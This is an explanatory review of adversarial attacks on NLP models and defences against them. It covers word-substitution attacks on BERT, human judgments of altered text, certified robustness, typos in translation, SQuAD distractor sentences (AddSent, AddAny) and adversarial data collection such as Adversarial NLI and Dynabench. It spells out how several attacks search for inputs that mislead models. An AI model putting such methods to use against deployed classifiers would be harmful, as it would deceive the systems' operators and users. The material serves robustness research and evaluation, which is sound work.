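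In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to how researchers had asked judges about meaning. Jin and colleagues had asked whether two sentences were similar, and the scores averaged 0.91 out of 1 on MR. People may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the changed word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and set 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. In one of the worst cases, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

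A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic search. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges who saw a mixture of real MR reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and showed the results to 378 people. Participants gave the correct sentiment label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. The gap of about 17 points is a better estimate of the harm done by the edits than the error rate on altered reviews alone, because people also disagree with the dataset's labels for some unaltered reviews.

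Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and 55.4% of BAE's, which is close to the 50% that guessing would give. They also rated how well the texts preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 4, giving TextFooler 2.47 and BAE 1.7. Garg and Ramakrishnan's three annotators had instead labelled BAE's replacements correctly slightly more often than TextFooler's, but the larger study is stronger evidence. BERT tends to propose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which would explain why BAE and BERT-Attack scored lower than TextFooler.

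Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Heavier editing made people more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they chose the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that existing attacks were impractical where people read the text, though other researchers dispute that an attack must go unnoticed. The study covered only English reviews of up to 50 words. It also sampled lightly and heavily edited texts about equally, so it may have included more heavy edits than the attacks usually produce.

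### What stricter rules do to the success rate

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between the old and new words and to 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They had chosen these values by asking people which changes preserved meaning. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT. Judges did not rate the SNLI and MultiNLI texts.

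| Dataset | Success, original TextFooler | Success, stricter version | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

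These results greatly weaken the claim that near-synonyms fool BERT almost every time, but they do not show that BERT resists the other 85% to 95% of attempts. Strict similarity scores also reject some good substitutes, and a better search might find more examples that pass. HotFlip's word-level attack had also found few examples under strict rules. BERT still clearly fails on some of the substitutions that pass. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" switched its answer from negative to positive.

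Morris and colleagues used TextAttack, a software toolkit that several of them had helped build, to separate the effect of an attack's constraints from that of its search method. *TextAttack* (2020) divides an attack into its goal, its constraints, the kinds of edit allowed and the search method, so researchers can replace one part while keeping the others fixed. It includes 16 published attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues later used it to generate all the altered texts in their study.

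Under the same rules, the genetic search did slightly better on MR than TextFooler's own search. It succeeded on 95.0% of texts with TextFooler's original rules, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, and on 12.0% compared with 10.6% with the stricter rules. TextFooler had earlier been reported to have higher success rates than the genetic search because its rules were looser. Its search did need far fewer queries, 77 per text with the original rules, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

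### Guarantees against every listed substitute

Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data and found no benefit on new reviews, although the classifier learned the added ones almost perfectly. Jin and colleagues reported a small gain on MR, where BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Li and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on MultiNLI from 7.9% to 23.1%. Morris and colleagues found no significant change on MR after training on altered texts from either version of TextFooler.

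A model may withstand the edits that one search tries and still fail on edits that the search misses, as the exhaustive tests on typos showed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia, Percy Liang and their co-authors sought to guarantee robustness to every combination of permitted substitutes. They used interval bound propagation, which Huang and colleagues also applied to both synonyms and typos.

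For synonyms, the program takes a word and its permitted substitutes and finds the lowest and highest values of each number in their embeddings. It then calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer.

Suppose a toy classifier turns the two words of a review into numbers a and b, and calls the review positive if 2a − b is above zero. The first word can be "good" (0.8), "fine" (0.5) or "great" (1.1), so a lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The second can be "film" (0.1), "movie" (0.2) or "picture" (−0.1), so b lies between −0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so all nine versions of the review must be classified as positive. The program can establish this without running the classifier on any of them.

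In a real network, the calculated ranges are often wider than they need to be, because the calculation doesn't account for how numbers depend on one another. If two numbers inside the toy classifier both equal a, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their ranges allows anything from −0.6 to 0.6. This extra width builds up from layer to layer. Jia, Liang and their co-authors reduced it by training the network to lower the upper limit on its loss, which favours parameters that keep the ranges narrow.

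If the worst score in the final range still favours the correct label, no combination of the listed substitutes can change the classifier's answer for that text. If it does not, the text may still be safe, because the range may include scores that no combination can produce. The guarantee does not cover inserted words, reordered sentences or synonyms missing from the list. If a listed substitute changes the text's true label, a classifier that never changes its answer will also be wrong on that version.

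The method worked for small networks but not for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to use. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that other methods avoid the layer-by-layer calculation and so apply to any classifier. One of them, SAFER, takes a vote over many copies of a text with random substitutions. In the comparison in *Certified Robustness*, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% as its settings became more protective. The paper's own method guaranteed a correct answer for 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

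## Typos and other naturally occurring noise

Most misspellings in a model's input come from people who typed too fast or did not know the spelling. Researchers call these errors natural noise, and they use the term synthetic noise for errors that a program inserts at random. Neither kind involves an attacker who picks the most harmful edit, so tests with either one measure how reliable a model is for ordinary users.

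In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three systems that translate into English. The char2char system reads and writes single characters, Nematus works with fragments of words, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from its characters. The test texts were TED talks in German and Czech, and also in French for charCNN.

No set of misspelled talks with translations existed, so Belinkov and Bisk collected errors from records of corrections. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit histories, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' texts, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then used a program to replace every word in the talks that had a misspelling in the collection with that misspelling, which changed 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and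 51% in the Czech.

They also made four kinds of synthetic noise and applied each to every word that was long enough:

- a swap of two neighbouring letters inside the word ("noise" becomes "nosie")
- a scramble of all letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
- a full scramble ("iones")
- a keyboard error, which replaces one letter with a neighbouring key ("noide").

The table shows the results for German in BLEU, the 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, which gives no credit for synonyms.

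| System | Unaltered | Natural errors | Swaps | Keyboard errors | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors did the least harm, but they also affected fewer words, so the table does not show that they are easier to translate. People cope much better than translation models with some of this noise. A German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence with scrambled inner letters, while Nematus copied most of the words untranslated.

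Natural errors lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's own spelling checker raised it to only 25.0. On Czech, the checker lowered the score slightly, because it often offered a long list of possible word forms.

### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. Each row of the table is a German model trained on one kind of text, and the columns give its BLEU on four test sets.

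| Training text | Unaltered | Full scramble | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Mixture of all three | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of noise barely helped with the others, except that training on harsher scrambles helped with milder ones. The model trained on full scrambles scored 33.44 on swaps, but a model trained on swaps scored only 2.19 on full scrambles. Training on the mixture worked on all three kinds of noise but lowered the score on unaltered text by 3.5 points.

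The score of 34.59 for natural errors probably overstates the model's robustness. The training and test errors came from the same German collection, which covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The training text must have contained many of the misspellings in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

To find out why synthetic noise had prepared the models so badly, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors by hand. About a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third had missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". Their synthetic noise included neither kind of error. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported better results with four kinds of noise, including inserted letters. Training on them recovered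 between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors. The poor results in 2017 were therefore partly due to the choice of synthetic errors.

### Comments from Reddit

Few people misspell 40% of their words, and *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) offers a more realistic test, built from Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. The researchers used two filters to find comments unlike the clean text that translation systems usually train on. English and French comments had to contain at least one word missing from a large clean corpus. Comments in all three languages had to contain at least one line that was less probable, under a language model trained on clean text, than 99% of the lines in that corpus. Professional translators translated the comments, and the researchers kept about 1,000 checked sentence pairs for each direction.

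The English comments contained 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, about ten times as many as a standard news test set but far fewer than the altered TED talks. They also contained slang, emojis, swearing and dropped words. An English-to-French translation system had a BLEU score of 33.52 on news but 21.77 on the comments. Further training on 36,058 text pairs from Reddit raised its score on the comments to 29.73.

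Misspellings account for only part of that gap. One French comment with no spelling errors reads "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means that the writer misses sulking in the underground and wonders if that is bad. The system's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro". The comment is hard to translate because it uses an idiom and spoken word order. Such difficulties may also explain why training on synthetic noise had no clear effect on MTNT scores.

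News and Reddit comments also differ in subject and style, so comparing scores on the two cannot isolate the effect of noise. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out that no cleaned version of the Reddit comments exists for a direct comparison. Of the models tested there, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated MTNT best.

### How a typo changes the tokens

Nematus and many later models split words using byte pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. To split a new word, it starts with the word's characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

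Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, illustrate this with the word "unrelated". Eight merges build it from its letters: re, at, ed, un, ated, rel, related, unrelated. If somebody swaps two letters and types "unrealted", the merge for "at" no longer applies, because an l separates the a from the t, and every later merge that depends on it fails too.

| Spelling | Tokens after these eight merges |
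|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated |
| unrealted | un, re, a, l, t, ed |

The misspelling is an invented example, and a real list of thousands of merges might join some of these pieces, but the effect is the same. The model receives a series of embeddings for fragments instead of the embedding of "unrelated", and most of the fragments have little to do with the word's meaning. Provilkov and colleagues found that common letter sequences rarely appear as separate tokens, because BPE usually merges them into longer ones. A model therefore gets little training on the fragments.

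Tokenisation only partly explains these failures, since char2char does not split words into subwords and also failed on keyboard errors. A misspelling gives any of these models a sequence that was rare or absent in training.

Even "Hello World" can be split into subwords in several ways, and a model treats each as a different input. In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) proposed assigning a probability to every possible split of a sentence and drawing one at random each time the sentence comes up in training, so the model learns that different fragments can make up the same word. Provilkov and colleagues achieved a similar effect with ordinary BPE by skipping each possible merge with a probability of 0.1, only during training. They then tested the models on text with a one-letter error in about 10% of the words.

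| Direction | Training | BLEU, unaltered | BLEU, misspelled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Ordinary BPE | 32.69 | 29.71 | 2.98 |
| | BPE-dropout | 34.19 | 32.03 | 2.16 |
| English to German | Ordinary BPE | 27.41 | 24.45 | 2.96 |
| | BPE-dropout | 28.01 | 26.03 | 1.98 |

BPE-dropout reduced the loss in score from misspellings by between a quarter and a third, although the training text contained no added misspellings. It raised the score on misspelled German by 2.32 points, but much of that gain came from better translation in general, since the score on unaltered text also rose by 1.5 points.

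### Comparing damage to the source and the translation

A bad translation of a fully scrambled sentence may not be the system's fault, because the source may no longer be readable. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should count as successful only if it damages the translation more than the source. Their measure has two parts. The first, s_src, is the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1. The second, d_tgt, is the relative fall in the translation's similarity to a reference translation:

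d_tgt = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

If the similarity does not fall, d_tgt is 0. The attack's score is the sum of the two parts:

S = s_src + d_tgt

The damage to the source is 1 − s_src, so S is above 1 exactly when the translation has suffered more.

Michel and colleagues wanted an automatic measure of similarity to supplement human judgments. They compared three measures with human ratings and chose chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. On French sentences, chrF's correlation with the ratings was 0.586, compared with 0.415 for BLEU.

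In one French sentence, about reinvesting money in lawsuits, the attack misspelled three words. The source similarity was 0.8089, and the translation shrank to "de plus.", with a relative fall in target similarity (d_tgt) of 0.8406. The total of 1.65 makes this a clear success. The criterion is sensible, but chrF can misjudge single cases. When the attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", the source similarity was 0.5446 and d_tgt was 0, so the attack counted as a failure. However, the new translation, "This is. in 1969.", had lost the month. The source similarity was also low because two altered words make up much of a short sentence, even though most French readers would still understand it.

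Michel and colleagues used it to compare three gradient-guided ways of replacing words. Against a word-based recurrent system translating French, the average S was 1.00 for unrestricted replacements, 0.93 for words with similar embeddings and 1.10 for misspellings made mainly by swapping letters. Only the misspellings scored above 1 consistently across languages and systems. Training on them lowered the average d_tgt under the same attack from 0.236 to 0.157, without reducing BLEU on unaltered text.

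### Random typos and chosen typos

A classifier can do well on average on text with natural errors and still do badly in the worst case. If four of a sentence's 200 possible one-letter typos make the classifier fail, a random typo causes an error 2% of the time, but an attacker who can test all 200 will always find one that works.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much worst-case misspellings lower BERT's accuracy on SST film reviews. They tried every permitted edit to the inner letters of longer words until one changed the answer. One edit per review lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. In a human check, 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a model kept their sentiment.

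BERT did worse under this attack than a word-level recurrent network, whose accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-level network treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word. BERT splits each one into different tokens, which gives the attacker more inputs to try.

Pruthi and colleagues added a separate model that restores each word before the classifier receives it. The model represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters does not change the representation. It also uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. When it does not recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second model trained on more reviews, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

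| Defence for BERT | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, second model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Training on random typos left BERT slightly more vulnerable to typos chosen by an attacker. The second model restored words more accurately than the neutral-word version, with an error rate of 6.9% compared with 10.6%, but it protected BERT slightly less. The neutral word gives the attacker fewer options because it turns many misspellings into the same input. It can also erase correctly spelled names. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from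 89% to 84%.

### Typos in recent language models

Newer language models still lose accuracy when users make typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. Their program imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It picks neighbouring keys, makes more errors in long words, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers alone so that a typo cannot change the answer to a sum.

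With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on multiple-choice reading questions fell from just over 50 to about 45. Their score for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed. School mathematics scores fell more under heavy noise, from about 40 to about 27 with seven typos for every ten words. Larger models generally lost less. In the Gemma family, the average loss was 9.9% for the smallest model and 3.7% for the largest. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much bigger commercial systems.

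The models were more robust to these typos than to errors unrelated to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because their training text already contained many typos of the kind people make.

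## Distractor sentences and questions written to beat a model

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence, worded like the question but about something else, to the end of a SQuAD passage. This tested whether question-answering models detect a difference in meaning, whereas typos and near-synonyms test whether a model keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same.

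One passage, for example, says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, and the model answered "Jeff Dean".

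### How AddSent and AddAny work

Jia and Liang called their main method AddSent. It produces a distractor in four steps:

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in a word embedding. In the Super Bowl question, 38 becomes 37 and "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. **Invent a false answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up the false answer that Jia and Liang had assigned to that type. For a person, it is "Jeff Dean".
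3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 grammar rules combine the altered question with the false answer. Here the result would be something like "The quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV is Jeff Dean."
4. **Repair the sentence.** Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. In this case, a worker apparently took 37 for a jersey number.

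AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks an approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny searches for ten words that mislead the model, whether or not they form a grammatical sentence. It starts with ten common words chosen at random. For each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1.

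F1 is the usual score on SQuAD. Let P be the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and R the share of words in the correct answer that the model included. Then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80. To get the expected F1, the program multiplies the F1 of each possible answer by the probability the model gives it, then adds the results. If a model gives the correct answer, "John Elway", a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest among answers that share no words with it, its expected F1 is 0.8. A word that lowers this to 0.6 is worth keeping, even if "John Elway" is still the model's top answer. AddAny therefore needs the model's probabilities, and it can take thousands of queries per question.

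### Results on sixteen published models

The table shows average F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions. An ensemble combines the predictions of several copies of a model. Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on the four models they had used to develop their methods.

| Model | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 | – |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | – |
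| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 46.2 | 55.3 | – |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 37.4 | 47.7 | – |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 | 47.0 | – |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | – |
| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 39.4 | 50.3 | – |
| MPCM, single | 77.0 | 40.3 | 50.0 | – |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 33.9 | 44.8 | – |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 39.5 | 49.5 | – |
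| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 | – |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 | – |

AddSent lowered the models' average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. AddAny lowered the average for the four models it targeted to 6.7, but a version that could not use words from the question lowered it only to 46.1. Much of AddAny's effect therefore came from repeating the question's words.

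People also did worse on AddSent's passages, with F1 falling from 92.6 to 79.5. But this score counts the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, so people had up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. On AddOneSent, which uses one version, they scored 89.2. Of the models' errors, 96.6% came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's errors.

AddSent's distractors transferred well between models. Distractors chosen to mislead the BiDAF ensemble lowered the single Match-LSTM model's F1 to 32.7, close to the 27.3 from distractors chosen for that model. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well and left the same model's F1 at 48.8.

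### How distractors differ from word swaps

Word swaps expose models that are too sensitive and treat two texts with the same meaning as different. AddSent deliberately changes the meaning of a question while keeping most of its wording. A model that mostly matches words may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same, even though they are about different people and years. Jia and Liang called this fault overstability.

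The correct answer stays the same because the original passage is intact and the added sentence is about something else. This is much easier to check than whether a synonym preserves meaning. Jia and Liang examined 100 passages that had misled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. But few writers would put a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" in an article on the Super Bowl, so the results do not show how often users would encounter such failures.

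Training on distractors helped mainly against distractors of the same kind. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with unrepaired AddSent sentences, which raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and to reject the usual false answers.

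Later researchers tried to remove such shortcuts. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSent-Diverse, which varied the distractors, and SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer. Others looked for universal triggers that would work on many SQuAD passages.

### People as attackers

A program that generates attacks can make only the kinds of changes its designers planned. In human-in-the-loop collection, people write inputs that a particular model gets wrong, using whatever they know about language or the subject.

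Ettinger, Rao and colleagues made an early attempt in 2017 with a contest called *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, which they described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. "Builders" submitted systems, and "breakers" changed real sentences to make pairs of an original and an altered version. A pair broke a system if the system was right about one sentence and wrong about the other. One suggested pair for sentiment was "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", since a simple classifier might treat "mad" as negative.

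A breaker's score on each system was the system's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of pairs that broke it, and the final score was the average over all systems. Breakers scored more for breaking a good system than a poor one. Participation was low. Outside teams contributed three sentiment systems and the organisers added three more. No outside team entered a system for the other task, finding who did what to whom in a sentence. Two of the four teams that attacked the sentiment systems generated their changes with programs and used people only to check or select them. The breakers never worked with a live model and saw only its answers to a set of practice sentences.

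In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited Quizbowl players to write questions meant to beat a model. Quizbowl is an American quiz in which each question is a paragraph of clues that go from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed, the interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced those guesses.

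The answer to one example question is the composer Johannes Brahms. In the first draft, a clue named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who is mentioned in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the system answered correctly almost at once. When the writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, the system answered Chopin. It returned to the correct answer when a later clue mentioned "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", but got it wrong again when the writer gave the title in German.

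The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search-based system and 406 against a recurrent network. Experienced players did at least as well on 60 of these questions as on 60 ordinary ones, answering 89.7% correctly compared with 84.2%, and they interrupted earlier. For a third system, which the writers had not targeted in the first round, accuracy when given the whole question fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the new ones.

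Questions written against the search-based system also misled the neural networks, but the search-based system did well on questions written against the recurrent network. Wallace and colleagues also held a live match between strong human players and the best Quizbowl system of the time, using 40 questions written against the search-based system. The Quizbowl system lost 300 to 30. In 2017, it had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

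### The loop behind Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used people's successful attacks to train a stronger model, then asked people to attack that one. Researchers had already used the same loop on offensive language. The task here was natural language inference, as in SNLI, but with passages of several sentences in place of short image captions. Each round had four steps:

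1. **Write.** A crowdworker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a sentence that the passage proves, contradicts or leaves open, depending on the label.
2. **Test.** The model labels the sentence at once, and the worker sees the probability of each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. **Verify.** Two other people label each sentence that misled the model. If they disagree, a third decides.
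4. **Retrain.** The researchers train a new model on the collected sentences and earlier datasets. The test set contains only verified errors, but the training set also includes sentences that the model labelled correctly.

In the second round, one passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker, who had to contradict the passage, wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this sentence as following from the passage. One verifier agreed with the worker, another thought the passage neither supported nor contradicted the sentence, and a third broke the tie by agreeing with the worker.

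The table shows how the rounds changed. RoBERTa is a 2019 model with almost the same design as BERT but more training. In rounds 2 and 3, each attempt was tested against one of several versions of RoBERTa, chosen at random, so workers could not rely on a quirk of one version.

| Round | Model attacked | Source of passages | Training examples | Test examples | Verified error rate | Average tries |
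|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The third round's error rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.92%, so the models had become harder to mislead. The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set as Nie and colleagues added training data. The earlier datasets are SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence for or against them. Guessing would score about 33% on each round's test.

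| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

The lowest scores are partly due to the design, since the test sets contain only sentences that misled the model under attack. The gains from training are more informative. Replacing some of the SNLI and MultiNLI examples with the same number of new ones raised accuracy on practice sets from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1 and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3, so the gains did not come only from having more data. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

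It is less clear what the models had learned. Nie and colleagues also trained a model that received only the workers' sentences, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the full model, so having the passage helped very little on the later rounds. They attributed this to the difficulty of the test sets.

### Stronger models and a permanent platform

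*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used SQuAD again and varied the strength of the model that people had to beat. In separate experiments, crowdworkers wrote 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A question beat the model if the model's answer had an F1 score of 40 or less.

| Model to beat | Workers' success rate | Human F1 on the resulting test questions |
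|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 |

Questions that people wrote to beat stronger models were also harder for other people to answer. The questions shared fewer words with the passage than SQuAD's did and more often required background knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested whether such data would become useless once models improved. On questions that RoBERTa could not answer when trained on SQuAD, it scored 39.9 F1 after training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly, to 41.0, so old adversarial data was still useful for training.

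*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a permanent website, built by Facebook with several universities. Visitors or paid workers typed an example into a browser, saw the model's answer immediately, and could explain why they thought it had failed. Other people checked the errors. The researchers planned to replace the models with stronger ones after each round, because models were quickly reaching the top of the scale on standard benchmarks. On GLUE, a popular collection of language tests from 2018, this had taken about a year.

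Dynabench began with four tasks, which were inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Verified errors ranged from 33.24% of the examples for inference to 43.90% for hate speech. These rates are hard to compare with others. Almost all the inference examples came from *Adversarial NLI*, for which Nie and colleagues had reported an overall rate of 9.52%. Their rate was probably lower because they counted the total differently.

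### Whether the data suit one model and distort the task

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that standard benchmarks were failing but rejected writing questions to beat a model as the remedy. They argued that a test made from one model's errors leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if those skills are essential to the task. A new model can also score higher on such a test by making different errors rather than fewer.

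Suppose models A and B are both 90% accurate on the same 1,000 questions, with no errors in common. A would score 0% and B would score 100% on a test made only of the questions A got wrong.

*Adversarial NLI* had a similar result. After training on round 1, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on SNLI (92.8% to 91.3%) and on MultiNLI. But on round 2, whose writers had attacked RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 19.3% and BERT 32.6%. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had different weaknesses, but it also means a ranking based on round 2 would be wrong for the task as a whole. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same pattern in experiments on *Adversarial NLI* and the *Beat the AI* questions. Data collected against stronger models lowered scores in general, but lowered the attacked model's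 score disproportionately.

Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary tests, made larger and checked more carefully. They acknowledged that detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They also thought adversarial contests could be useful for comparing how hard it is to find errors in different systems.

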